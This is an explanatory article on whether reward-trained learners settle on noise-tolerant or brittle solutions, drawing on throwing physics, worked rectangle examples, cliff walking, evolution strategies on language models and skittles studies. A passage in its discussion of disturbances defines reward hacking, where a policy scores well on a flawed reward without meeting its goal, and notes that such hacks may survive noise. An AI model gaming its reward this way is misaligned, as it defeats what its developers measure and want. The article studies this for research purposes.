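# Whether training on a scalar reward selects robust or brittle solutions

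## What do robust, brittle and scalar reward mean here?

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number for each outcome, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. Researchers use the term both for one way people acquire skills and for a family of methods that train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Many tasks learned this way have more than one solution, and two solutions can earn the same number under normal conditions but very different numbers when there is a disturbance. A solution is robust to a disturbance if it keeps its performance when the disturbance occurs, and brittle if it does not.

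A basketball free throw shows the difference between robust and brittle solutions. The angle and speed at which the ball leaves the hand largely determine whether it goes in, and many combinations work. Barzykina (2017), in *The physics of an optimal basketball free throw*, calculated which combinations score when the player releases the ball two metres above the floor. At 7.59 metres per second, any angle from 47 to 57.5 degrees scores, so a player who aims for 52 degrees can be off by five degrees in either direction. At about 40.9 degrees, the lowest angle that can score, only one speed works. A shot thrown at exactly that angle and speed is worth as much as the 52-degree shot, but the smallest error in speed sends the ball into the rim.

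### Redundant tasks and the solution manifold

The free throw is a redundant task. Levac, Huber and Sternad (2019), in *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality*, call a task redundant when it has more execution variables (what the person adjusts) than result variables (what defines the outcome). An arm without its hand has seven degrees of freedom and the position of a fingertip has three, so a person can touch the same spot with many arm postures. If the target is a line instead of a spot, the task itself adds redundancy, because the person can touch any point on the line.

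The solution manifold is the set of all actions that achieve the goal exactly. For a throw at a single point, it is a curve on a chart of angle against speed. In basketball, the hoop is wider than the ball, so the scoring pairs fill a region of the chart, which Barzykina likens to a smile. The manifold has more dimensions when more joints and muscles are involved. *Efficient Gradient Estimation for Motor Control Learning* (2012) notes that a dart thrower without any noise would have a high-dimensional continuum of perfect throws to choose from, because the forces in an arm can vary over time in endless ways.

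How much a slip costs depends on where along the manifold the thrower stands. Venkadesan and Mahadevan (2017), in *Optimal strategies for throwing accurately*, worked this out for a simplified arm, a rigid bar on a hinge that releases a ball without air resistance. Write $\phi$ for the release angle, $\omega$ for the speed at which the arm turns, and $x$ for the place where the ball lands. For small errors in release, the landing error is roughly

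$$\delta x \approx \frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\,\delta\phi + \frac{\partial x}{\partial \omega}\,\delta\omega .$$

Some slips cancel out: the thrower lets go at a slightly wrong angle but with just the speed that the wrong angle needs, and so stays on the curve. Slips at right angles to the curve do the most harm, and they grow by a factor $\lambda$, where

$$\lambda^2 = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \omega}\right)^2 .$$

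A throw with a small $\lambda$ tolerates small errors. At the slowest speed that still reaches the target, small errors in angle make almost no difference, and all the sensitivity is to speed. At very high speeds, the throw is sensitive to angle instead. The most accurate throw is slightly faster than the slowest one that reaches the target. Venkadesan and Mahadevan measure accuracy as $1/\lambda$ and estimate that, for darts, the best overarm throw is 7 to 20 per cent more accurate than the best underarm throw.

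The factor $\lambda$ assumes tiny errors and gives angle and speed equal weight, but real throwers' errors have a particular size and shape. A solution is therefore noise-tolerant if its result changes little when the action varies by the learner's usual amount. *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* (Sternad, Abe and colleagues, 2011) uses a measure of this kind for a virtual game of skittles. It computes tolerance over a neighbourhood as wide as the players' own variability and distinguishes this from sensitivity at a point.

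The choice matters in practice because the best aim differs from person to person. Barzykina simulated a million throws for each combination of intended angle and speed. When angle and speed both varied by one per cent, the best aim was steeper and faster than the slowest scoring throw. As the errors in angle grew, the best aim moved towards the slowest throws, where the margin in angle is widest. No single aim is robust for everybody, since a player with a steady wrist should aim at a different point from a player with a steady sense of speed.

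### Scalar reward and signed error

A thrower can learn from signed error or from a scalar reward. Signed error gives the size and direction of a miss, such as thirty centimetres short. A scalar reward is a single number for how good the outcome was, such as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The number can be finer than that, like the points on a dartboard, but it doesn't indicate which way to change the throw.

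Research on human movement distinguishes error-based learning from reward-based learning. Tsay (2026), in *Motor Learning*, describes the first as driven by the difference between the sensed and predicted outcomes of a movement, and the second as driven by the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2015) gives the example of a reaching task, where the error can be the vector from the hand's final position to the target, while the reward can be just success or failure. A learner who receives only the reward must try different actions to find out which ones are rewarded, as *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning* points out.

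Signed error gets a learner onto the solution manifold faster than scalar reward does. *When Money Is Not Enough* (Manley, Dayan and Diedrichsen, 2014) describes a darts player who puts on prism glasses that shift the visual world to one side. The first dart misses in the direction of the shift, the next lands a little closer to the board, and within a few throws the player is back on target.

Once there, signed error has nothing more to offer, and a line of algebra shows why. Take any point on the manifold and let the errors in angle and speed be independent and average zero. To a first approximation the average landing error is

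$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\cdot 0 + \frac{\partial x}{\partial \omega}\cdot 0 = 0 ,$$

whatever the two slopes happen to be. The spread of the landing errors does depend on the slopes. Its variance is

$$\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^2\sigma_\phi^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \omega}\right)^2\sigma_\omega^2 ,$$

with $\sigma_\phi$ and $\sigma_\omega$ for the thrower's usual errors in angle and speed. An unforgiving throw scatters balls widely on both sides of the target and a forgiving one scatters them narrowly, but in both cases the misses to either side balance. A learner who corrects each throw by the last signed error will jitter about the curve and has no systematic reason to travel along it. This is the argument of Manley and colleagues, and it is sound as far as averages go. A learner could of course square the errors and compare the spreads. But a squared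 error has lost its sign; it has become a scalar score.

In people, reinforcement and error correction seem to have opposite effects on exploration. *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait* reports that reinforcement promotes exploration along the redundant dimensions of a task, because people move their aim towards a recent success, while error correction suppresses that exploration.

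If the thrower's actions vary, a score can rank the solutions on the manifold, because a throw that tolerates variation hits more often. But learning from a score alone raises the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many adjustable quantities caused a change in reward. After a miss, a darts player who knows only the score can't tell whether to change the wrist, the elbow, the speed of the throw or the posture of the trunk. Manley and colleagues see narrowing this down as a large part of a coach's job.

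### Policies and two kinds of noise

A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose actions, and it is usually a probability distribution. A thrower's policy might be a bell curve over release angles, centred on 45 degrees, and another over speeds. The expected reward of a policy is its average score over very many throws, which is the hit rate if a hit scores 1 and a miss scores 0.

Policy gradient methods are a common way to raise that average. The learner draws actions from the policy, compares each score with the score it expected, and shifts the policy towards actions that did better and away from those that did worse. If slightly steeper throws score more often, the centre of the bell curve moves towards steeper throws. The learner finds this direction by comparing many slightly different throws, so no one has to supply it, but the throws do have to vary.

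The variation has two sources. Execution noise is random variation in action that the learner cannot switch off, such as the tremor and mistiming of a human arm. Exploration noise is random variation that the learner or its designer adds in order to learn, and can reduce. Therrien and colleagues separate the two in a model of people learning to reach in a new direction from success and failure alone. The direction of the reach on trial $t$ is

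$$y_t = x_t + e_t + m_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the person's current aim, $e_t$ the exploration and $m_t$ the motor noise (their name for execution noise). After a success the aim moves by the exploration on that trial, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + e_t$; after a failure it stays put. The motor noise is missing from the update because the model assumes that people are aware of what they deliberately tried and unaware of how their arm strayed from it. Hill, Tripp and colleagues (2025), in *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, prefer a variant in which people explore only after a failure, while motor noise affects every reach.

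An onlooker sees only the sum of execution noise and exploration noise, but the two affect robustness differently. Execution noise remains after learning ends, so a person who has settled on an unforgiving throw keeps losing reward because of it. Exploration noise can shrink to zero. If a program trains in a noiseless simulator and its designer gradually reduces exploration (a practice called annealing) and finally turns it off, a brittle solution and a noise-tolerant one end up earning exactly the same reward.

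### The disturbances

Slips of the hand are only one of the things that can go wrong after learning. Five kinds of disturbance matter here:

- The learner's own action noise: a hand releases the ball late, or a motor turns a little too far.
- Changed dynamics, so that the same action has a different effect. The ball is heavier, the floor is slippery, or the real robot does not quite match the simulated one.
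- Changed parameters of the network. The parameters of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts, and a small change to them can alter the policy in many situations at once.
- An opponent searching for weaknesses, who picks the most damaging disturbance within some limit where chance would pick any.
- A reward that mismeasures the goal. The learner may then engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as measured without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

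Evidence about one of these does not carry over to another without an argument. For example, Venkadesan and Mahadevan find in their throwing model that, for one target above the shoulder, the best underarm throw is more robust to small slips in release than the best overarm throw. But the underarm throw is brittle to errors in planning, because its advantage is confined to a narrow range of angles and a thrower who slightly misjudges the best angle loses it.

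Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks in which they can disturb what an agent observes, what it does or how its surroundings behave. They note that designers usually make a policy robust to only one type of disturbance, and that such policies remain vulnerable in practice. In one experiment they corrupted the observations of a simulated four-legged walker. Performance fell further when a language model chose the corruption than under uniform random noise from the same range. The harm a disturbance does therefore depends on who or what selects it as well as on its range.

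Arguments that do link two kinds of robustness come with conditions. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) consider policies in a flat region, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly alter the reward. Their proposition connects this flatness to robustness against disturbed actions, through a term for how strongly the policy's average action responds to its parameters. For changed dynamics and rewards, they offer simulations and an intuition they label informal.

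Drawing conclusions about the true goal from a measured reward requires more assumptions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the same proposition and also assumes that the measured reward varies smoothly with the action and that the true reward never changes faster than some fixed rate. A goal that is either hit or missed violates the last condition, because the true reward jumps from 1 to 0 at the rim.

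A mismeasured reward also differs in kind from the other four, because a policy that exploits a faulty score may keep exploiting it through any amount of noise, and in that sense be robust. For a similar reason, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that reward hacks are more brittle than honest solutions in general, arguing that hacking is not a natural category for the model or its reward function. This is an opinion without supporting data, but it is reason enough not to assume that a search for noise-tolerant solutions will remove the hacks.

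### The question in testable form

With these terms, an experiment can test which solutions training reaches among those with equal noiseless reward. The experimenter needs a redundant task, a set of solutions that score the same without disturbance, and a measure of how well each performs under a specified disturbance. The learner then trains with the score as its only guide. It may settle on robust solutions or brittle ones, or stop at whichever equal-scoring solution it reaches first.

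The two throws must earn equal reward without noise, because if the forgiving throw also scored more when thrown perfectly, a learner could choose it without any regard to noise. Effort can mislead in the same way, since some solutions on the manifold are less tiring than others and a person may choose a forgiving throw because it is easy.

The answer also depends on which disturbances were present during training. Gu and colleagues trained standard algorithms to control a simulated running robot and added random noise to its observations or actions, either during both training and testing or only during testing. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agent had not trained with noise.

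## Why would maximising an average score favour noise-tolerant solutions?

When a learner's actions vary around the one it intends, its score is averaged over the actions it actually takes. If two intended actions would score equally when executed perfectly, the one whose score falls less when the learner errs has the higher average. A learner trained to increase its average score therefore tends to shift toward that action. How fast it shifts, and whether it gets there, depends on how large the errors are and how long the learner keeps making them.

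### The smoothed reward

Write $\mu$ for the aim, $\varepsilon$ for the slip on one attempt and $r$ for the score. The slips average zero, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes their size: its diagonal holds the variance of each adjustable quantity, and its other entries show how far errors in different quantities go together. The learner's expected reward is

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(\mu+\varepsilon)\right].$$

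Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* that averaging the score over Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise is a convolution. It replaces the score at each point with a weighted average of nearby scores. This smooths the score landscape and lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones.

For small slips, a Taylor expansion shows how much height a peak loses. To second order,

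$$r(\mu+\varepsilon) \approx r(\mu) + \nabla r(\mu)^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}\nabla^2 r(\mu)\,\varepsilon .$$

The middle term averages to zero because the slips do. The last term does not, because it contains squares and products of slips, and their averages are the entries of $\Sigma$. So

$$J(\mu) \approx r(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma\,\nabla^2 r(\mu)\right).$$

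Here $\nabla^2 r$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\operatorname{tr}$ sums the diagonal of a matrix. If every quantity has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the extra term is $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures. At a maximum the curvatures are negative or zero, so the term is a penalty that is larger where the reward falls away more steeply.

The reward $r(\mu)$ is constant along the solution manifold, so only the curvature term can move the learner along it. The speed of this movement is proportional to the variance of the noise, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter. Movement also requires the curvature to vary along the manifold. If every solution is equally sharp, the penalty is the same for all of them and training doesn't favour any.

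The learner can climb $J$ without knowing any slopes or curvatures. For independent Gaussian noise, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the gradient as

$$\nabla J(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v\, r(\mu+\sigma v)\right],$$

where $v$ is a draw of standard normal noise. The learner multiplies each slip by the score that followed and averages the results.

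This recipe requires the learner to know its slips. In the reaching model of Therrien and colleagues, people know their exploration $e$ but not their motor noise $m$, and the aim moves by $e$ after a success. If both are Gaussian and independent, the average movement of the aim is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e\, r(x+e+m)\right] = \sigma_e^2\,\nabla J(x),$$

where $J$ averages over both kinds of noise. Both kinds help to determine which aims are good, but exploration alone provides the overall factor $\sigma_e^2$. A learner of this type that stops exploring no longer moves away from the aims where its motor noise does most harm.

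### An example with two numbers

Suppose a learner cuts rectangles that should have an area of 1. It chooses the sides $a$ and $b$ and receives the reward $-(ab-1)^2$. The solution manifold is the curve $ab=1$, which includes a square with sides (1, 1) and a thin strip with sides (4, 0.25). Both earn the maximum reward of 0 if the cuts are exact.

Now let each cut be off by an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying out the square and averaging gives

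$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = (ab-1)^2 + \sigma^2(a^2+b^2) + \sigma^4 .$$

The middle term is the curvature penalty from the general formula. The last term is the only part the second-order approximation misses, and because it is constant, it does not affect where the learner goes. The first term is zero on the manifold. For $\sigma=0.1$, the expected loss is 0.0201 for the square and 0.1607 for the strip, eight times as much. The strip's loss is higher because an error of 0.1 in its short side changes the area by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the same error in a side of the square.

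The square is the best solution only because both cuts have the same error. With separate errors $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the penalty on the manifold is about $\sigma_b^2a^2+\sigma_a^2b^2$, which is smallest at $a=\sqrt{\sigma_a/\sigma_b}$. If the error in $a$ is sixteen times the error in $b$, the most tolerant rectangle is the strip (4, 0.25).

To see how the learner moves, let it follow the gradient of expected cost downhill at unit rate, with equal noise on both sides again. The penalty $\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)$ pulls both sides towards zero. That makes the area too small, and the area term pushes back. What remains is the part of the motion that hardly changes the area, in which the long side gets shorter and the short side longer. Measure the position along the curve by $s=\tfrac12\ln(a/b)$, which is 0 for the square and 1.39 for the strip. Then

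$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx -2\sigma^2\,\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Solving this equation shows that only the accumulated variance, $V=\int\sigma^2\,dt$, matters:

$$\sinh(2s) = \sinh(2s_0)\,e^{-4V},$$

with $s_0$ for the starting position. At a constant $\sigma=0.1$, the learner needs about 93 units of time to get from the strip to a rectangle with $a=1.1$. At $\sigma=0.05$ it needs about 373. By comparison, errors in the area disappear within a fraction of one unit, so the cost without noise would look fully learned long before the learner had moved far along the curve.

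### Reducing the noise instead

The learner can also lower its expected cost by staying where it is and slipping less. Nachum and colleagues prove a general version of this for Gaussian policies. The derivative of the smoothed value with respect to the covariance is half its Hessian:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Sigma} = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla^2 J .$$

Wherever the smoothed reward curves downwards, less noise means more reward. The Nachum result also shows which noise to reduce. Errors in $b$ cause almost all of the strip's lost reward, so a steadier cut on the short side is nearly as good as steadier cuts on both.

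The two improvements compete. A learner at (4, 0.25) can match the square's 0.0201 without moving if it reduces $\sigma$ from 0.1 to about 0.035. If it adjusts $a$, $b$ and $\ln\sigma$ together by gradient descent at the same rate, the noise shrinks much faster than the rectangle changes shape. By the time $a$ has fallen from 4 to 2, $\sigma$ has fallen more than five hundredfold, and the drift, which is proportional to $\sigma^2$, has almost stopped. Other learning rates would give other figures, but at a sharp solution the noise typically shrinks first, because the sharper the solution, the more the learner gains immediately by reducing its noise.

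People also become less variable with practice, so a falling error rate alone does not show that someone has moved to a more noise-tolerant solution.

### What annealing leaves behind

Let the designer reduce the variance according to $\sigma^2 = 0.01\,e^{-0.05t}$. The noise starts at the familiar $\sigma=0.1$ and fades away. The accumulated variance can never exceed $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. Because the fraction in the drift equation is always below 1, the total drift in $s$ is at most $2\times0.2=0.4$. A learner that starts at (4, 0.25) therefore stops with

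$$a \ge 4e^{-0.4} \approx 2.68 .$$

In the more exact solution, the end point is about (2.70, 0.37). At the end of training, this rectangle has zero loss, as the square does. If noise of $\sigma=0.1$ returns, its loss rises to about 0.074, nearly four times the square's.

A slower schedule can avoid the bound in theory. If $\sigma^2=0.01/(1+t)$, the accumulated variance grows without limit and the learner eventually approaches the square. But the variance accumulates only logarithmically, so reaching $a=1.1$ would take more than $10^{40}$ units of time. With a small constant noise of $\sigma=0.02$, the learner reaches $a=1.1$ in about 2,300 units, provided it can still learn from its slips.

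Designers have good reasons for switching noise off. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, study the common practice of training with noise and then deploying the policy without it. They note that random behaviour is undesirable in settings such as autonomous driving and industrial plants. Suppose the noiseless score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the actions. A policy that is optimal under action noise then falls short of the best noiseless policy, once the noise is off, by at most

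$$2L\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. They also construct a case in which the shortfall is at least $0.28L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the dependence on the noise is real.

On this view, the gap between the smoothed and the original objective is an error that the designer should make small. But this gap is also why training favours noise-tolerant solutions. Montenegro and colleagues obtain convergence to the best deterministic policy by choosing less noise the more accuracy they want, which requires more training data. Reducing the noise in this way also weakens the selection for noise-tolerant solutions.

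### Cliff walking

Slips can affect what a learner prefers even when actions are discrete. A standard teaching example is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, and each row further from the edge adds two.

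The agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, its estimates of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in square $s$. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but on one move in ten it picks a direction at random. After each move it shifts the old estimate towards a new one. Two algorithms compute the new one differently:

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b).$$

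Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the next square and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, set to 1 in this example. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. Q-learning uses the best available action, whatever the agent does.

Sarsa therefore learns the value of each square for an agent that sometimes moves at random, while Q-learning learns its value for an agent that will make no more random moves. On each square beside the cliff, the chance of a random step over the edge is 2.5 per cent, which lowers the score by 2.5 points on average. Over ten such squares, the agent loses more points on average than it would by taking a detour of two moves, so Sarsa learns the longer, safer route. Q-learning learns the route along the edge and earns less than Sarsa during training, because it still explores and sometimes falls off.

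Whether training favours the safer path depends on the rate of exploration. By the same rough arithmetic, the two-move detour no longer improves the average score once fewer than about one move in 125 is random. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both algorithms end up taking the path along the edge.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves the general result for Sarsa with a table of values. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state but becomes greedy in the limit, and the learning rates meet standard conditions, Sarsa converges to a policy that is optimal when the agent doesn't explore. For example, the agent can explore with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If exploration never fades, Sarsa converges only to a policy that is optimal in a restricted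 sense that accounts for the random actions.

They also give a small example in which the best choice changes with the amount of exploration. In one of three states, the agent can go left or right. Without exploration, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, going left is better, at 58.8 compared with 58.6, because going right leads to a state where a random choice can greatly reduce the reward.

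In cliff walking, the edge route is better than the detour when nobody slips, so a learner that anneals its exploration has a reason to return to the edge. In the rectangle example, the square and the strip tie without noise, so annealing gives the learner no reason to go back to the strip and leaves it at whichever solution it has reached. A tied manifold is therefore a cleaner test of how noise affects the choice of solution.

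Deterministic policy gradient methods are a counterpart to Q-learning in continuous control. The agent adds noise to its actions to gather experience but learns the value of the noiseless action. Nachum and colleagues observe that such methods ignore the smoothing that comes from averaging value over noisy actions. Two agents can thus train on the same scalar reward with the same exploration noise, but only the one whose objective accounts for that noise is pushed towards noise-tolerant solutions.

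### Where the curvature formula fails

The second-order formula assumes that the reward is smooth on the scale of the noise. A hit-or-miss reward violates this assumption because it is 1 inside some region and 0 outside. Its curvature is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, so the formula predicts no preference between solutions.

The exact average favours the more noise-tolerant rectangle. If a rectangle counts as a hit when its area is within 0.2 of the target, then with $\sigma=0.1$ the square hits about 84 per cent of the time and the strip about 38 per cent. Noise turns the jump in score at the edge of the hit region into a gradual change in the hit rate that a learner can climb. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the general property that a Gaussian-smoothed function has a gradient everywhere, even if the original does not.

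A pass/fail reward can strongly favour tolerant solutions when slips often cross the rim, but it hardly favours them when slips rarely do. At $\sigma=0.01$ the strip misses less than once in a million attempts, so a learner would almost never see evidence against it. Under the squared cost, the same reduction in noise makes the push towards tolerant solutions a hundred times weaker but doesn't remove it.

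Suppose the score rises by 1 for every unit a learner moves towards an edge and drops to −100 beyond it. The score is linear before the edge, so its curvature at the aim is zero, but the exact average is still highest when the learner aims short of the edge. When the noise has standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$, the best aim is about 0.35 short of the edge, and with $\sigma=0.01$ it is about 0.04 short. The safety margin is a few standard deviations wide, so it shrinks as the noise does.

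When noise is large, the aim that does best on average can be a bad action. In the rectangle example, the expected cost is lowest at $a=b=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$, which is off the manifold. For $\sigma=0.1$ this is 0.995, a negligible distance from the manifold. As $\sigma$ grows, the best aim moves further inwards, and once $\sigma$ reaches 1 it is (0, 0), a rectangle with no area, which costs 1 when executed perfectly.

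Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, demonstrated this on simple landscapes with two variables. Their method keeps a Gaussian cloud of fixed width and moves its centre towards a higher average score. One landscape, the Donut, is a smooth hill with a small hole of zero reward at the summit:

- With $\sigma=0.16$, the centre of the cloud settled in the middle of the hole, where the score is lowest, because most of the cloud lay on the high ground around it.
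- With $\sigma=0.04$, it stood back far enough for the tail of the cloud to avoid the hole.
- With $\sigma=0.002$, it settled right at the edge, much as ordinary gradient ascent does.

On another landscape, the reward rose along a path that kept narrowing. A wide cloud could not follow it far, while a gradient follower reached the end. Stopping early is a failure only if the learner will later be able to act precisely enough to use the better solution farther along the path.

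*Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that the best solution to the smoothed problem is not, in general, guaranteed to be near the best solution to the original one. The highest average score in the smoothed problem cannot exceed the highest original score, and the gap between them depends on the shape of the landscape and the size of the noise.

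### Noise on parameters instead of actions

So far the noise has disturbed actions. A designer can instead disturb the parameters of the policy. Montenegro and colleagues compare the two. With action noise, the agent draws a new slip at every step. With parameter noise, it perturbs the policy once at the start of an attempt and then acts on the perturbed policy without further noise. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $J_D(\theta)$ for the noiseless score, the objective becomes

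$$J_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[J_D(\theta+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The same derivation holds with $\theta$ in place of $\mu$. Among solutions that score equally well, the learner drifts towards parameters that it can change without losing much reward.

A policy can tolerate changes to its parameters without tolerating changes to its actions. This happens with the rectangles if the policy stores the logarithms of the sides, so that $a=e^{\theta_1}$ and $b=e^{\theta_2}$. Noise on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ then multiplies each side by a random factor. A ten per cent error in one side changes the area by ten per cent whatever the shape, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ lowers the expected score by 0.0207 for the square, the strip and every shape in between. Parameter noise therefore doesn't favour the square over the strip, although cutting errors would still lower the score eight times as much for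 the strip.

Noise on the weights can also favour one solution over another when noise outside the network does not. Suppose a neural network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and the correct output equals the input. With an input of 1, noise on the weights gives the original loss formula and pushes the network towards (1, 1). Noise on the output adds $\sigma^2$ to the loss at every solution. Networks with weights (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) compute the same function, so any disturbance outside the network affects both equally.

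The timing of the noise also matters, because a new error at each step can partly cancel an earlier one, while a perturbed parameter stays wrong for the whole attempt. In the experiments in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), noise drawn once per attempt led to steadier learning than noise drawn at each step, but too much of it harmed learning. The bound on the loss from switching the noise off has the same form in both cases, except that for parameter noise $d$ is the number of parameters, which may be in the billions for a large network.

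The best-known methods of this kind are evolution strategies. They create many randomly perturbed copies of a network, score each copy and move the parameters towards the perturbations that scored better. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines the aim as the highest average score over the population of copies. Lehman and colleagues argue that this version favours robust parameters because its noise has a fixed size, so it can improve the average only by moving the parameters. They expect the conflict between moving the parameters and shrinking the noise to return in versions that also adjust the noise's variance.

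Whether the curvature matters in practice depends on the size of the perturbation. Noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters moves the network a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which can be large even when $\sigma$ is tiny. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$ as networks grow, the update converges to the ordinary gradient for a broad class of objectives. The preference for flat regions then fades. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) likewise concludes that evolution strategies approximate the gradient of the unperturbed policy only if the perturbations are small enough.

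Experiments on language models have used larger noise than that. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 perturbed copies per step and $\sigma=0.001$. For that many parameters, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.000012. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't set an exact threshold, but the measurements also indicate that curvature mattered. Late in training, perturbed copies scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. Often all 30 scored worse, but the model kept improving because the differences between the copies still showed which directions were better.

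Dailey and colleagues explain the drop with the penalty derived above. If $Q$ is the matrix of downward curvatures, the copies score on average

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

less than the original. This alone does not show that training seeks flat regions. Their model treats $Q$ as constant in the neighbourhood, and a constant penalty lowers every nearby score equally without favouring any of them. In the Sudoku run, moreover, the average loss from a perturbation grew during training. That is weak evidence against a search for flatness, since a model that can barely solve the puzzles at the start has little to lose.

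Moving far through parameter space also doesn't show that a learner favours noise-tolerant solutions. The equations for drift describe the average update, but a real learner estimates that update from a limited number of samples, and the errors move its parameters at random. These movements can accumulate in directions that hardly affect the reward, because nothing corrects them there.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how much of the movement such a random walk can explain. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model both with evolution strategies and with GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method for language models. The two reached similar accuracy, but on the first task evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 times as far. For a pure random walk, the expected squared distance is

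$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ the number of steps and $N$ the number of copies. With their settings of $\alpha=0.00075$, $T=100$ and $N=30$, the predicted distance is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After four tasks the prediction is 173, and they measured 173.00. Almost all of the distance is what chance alone would produce, so any systematic drift towards flat regions must be small by comparison.

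## Do practised people settle where their own errors matter least?

People keep making small errors when they throw, even after practice. If this noise affects them as the theory predicts, practice should move them along the solution manifold towards more forgiving throws. To test this, a researcher has to know how forgiving every possible throw is, including throws that nobody makes. A computer can calculate this in advance for a simulated ball.

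### The skittles task

Much of the evidence comes from a virtual game of skittles that Müller and Sternad introduced in *Accuracy and Variability in Goal Oriented Movements* (2004) and related papers. In the pub game, a ball hangs on a string from a post, and the player swings it around the post to knock down a skittle on the far side. In the virtual version, the player rests a forearm on a lever that turns at the elbow and grips a ball at the end of the lever. The player then swings the arm and lifts a finger to release a simulated ball on a screen.

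The angle and speed of the arm at release determine the whole flight. Abe and Sternad (2013), in *Directionality in distribution and temporal structure of variability in skill acquisition*, model the ball as if springs were pulling it back towards the post. Its position at time $t$ is

$$x(t)=A_x\sin(\omega t+\varphi_x)\,e^{-t/\tau},\qquad y(t)=A_y\sin(\omega t+\varphi_y)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The release sets the amplitudes $A$ and the phases $\varphi$. The frequency of the swing is $\omega$, and $\tau$ determines how quickly the swing dies down. A throw's error is the shortest distance between the ball's path and the centre of the target.

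Researchers simulate the throw for every pair of angle and speed and map the resulting errors, with angle on one axis and speed on the other. The solution manifold is a curve on this map. The error rises slowly on both sides of some stretches of the curve, but along other stretches it rises steeply, or jumps because the ball hits the post. Moving the target or the post changes the map, so experimenters can choose where small deviations in angle or speed add little error.

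### Tolerance, noise and covariation

Müller and Sternad attribute improvement with practice to three components. A thrower can move to a part of the map where the same scatter reduces accuracy less (tolerance), or can reduce the scatter itself (noise reduction). Errors in angle and speed can also come to offset each other, so the cloud of throws stretches along the manifold (covariation).

Their original method compares one block of practice with the next and divides the change in score into three parts. Pendt, Reuter and Müller (2011), in *Motor Skill Learning, Retention, and Control Deficits in Parkinson's Disease*, write it as

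$$\Delta\text{Score} = \Delta T + \Delta N + \Delta C .$$

A program finds the part due to covariation by shuffling the angles and speeds within each block, which breaks up their pairing, and measuring how much the result changes. It then finds the part due to tolerance by shifting the shuffled throws to the average location of the next block and measuring the change again. The rest counts as noise reduction. According to Pendt and colleagues, Müller and Sternad found that tolerance contributed most in over 70 per cent of cases at the start of practice.

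Cohen and Sternad (2008), in *Variability in motor learning*, turned the components into costs. Each cost is the amount by which the average error of a set of 60 throws would fall if one component were ideal:

- For the tolerance cost, a program moves the whole cloud of throws around the map without changing its size or shape. It tries a grid of 600 by 600 positions and keeps the one with the lowest average error.
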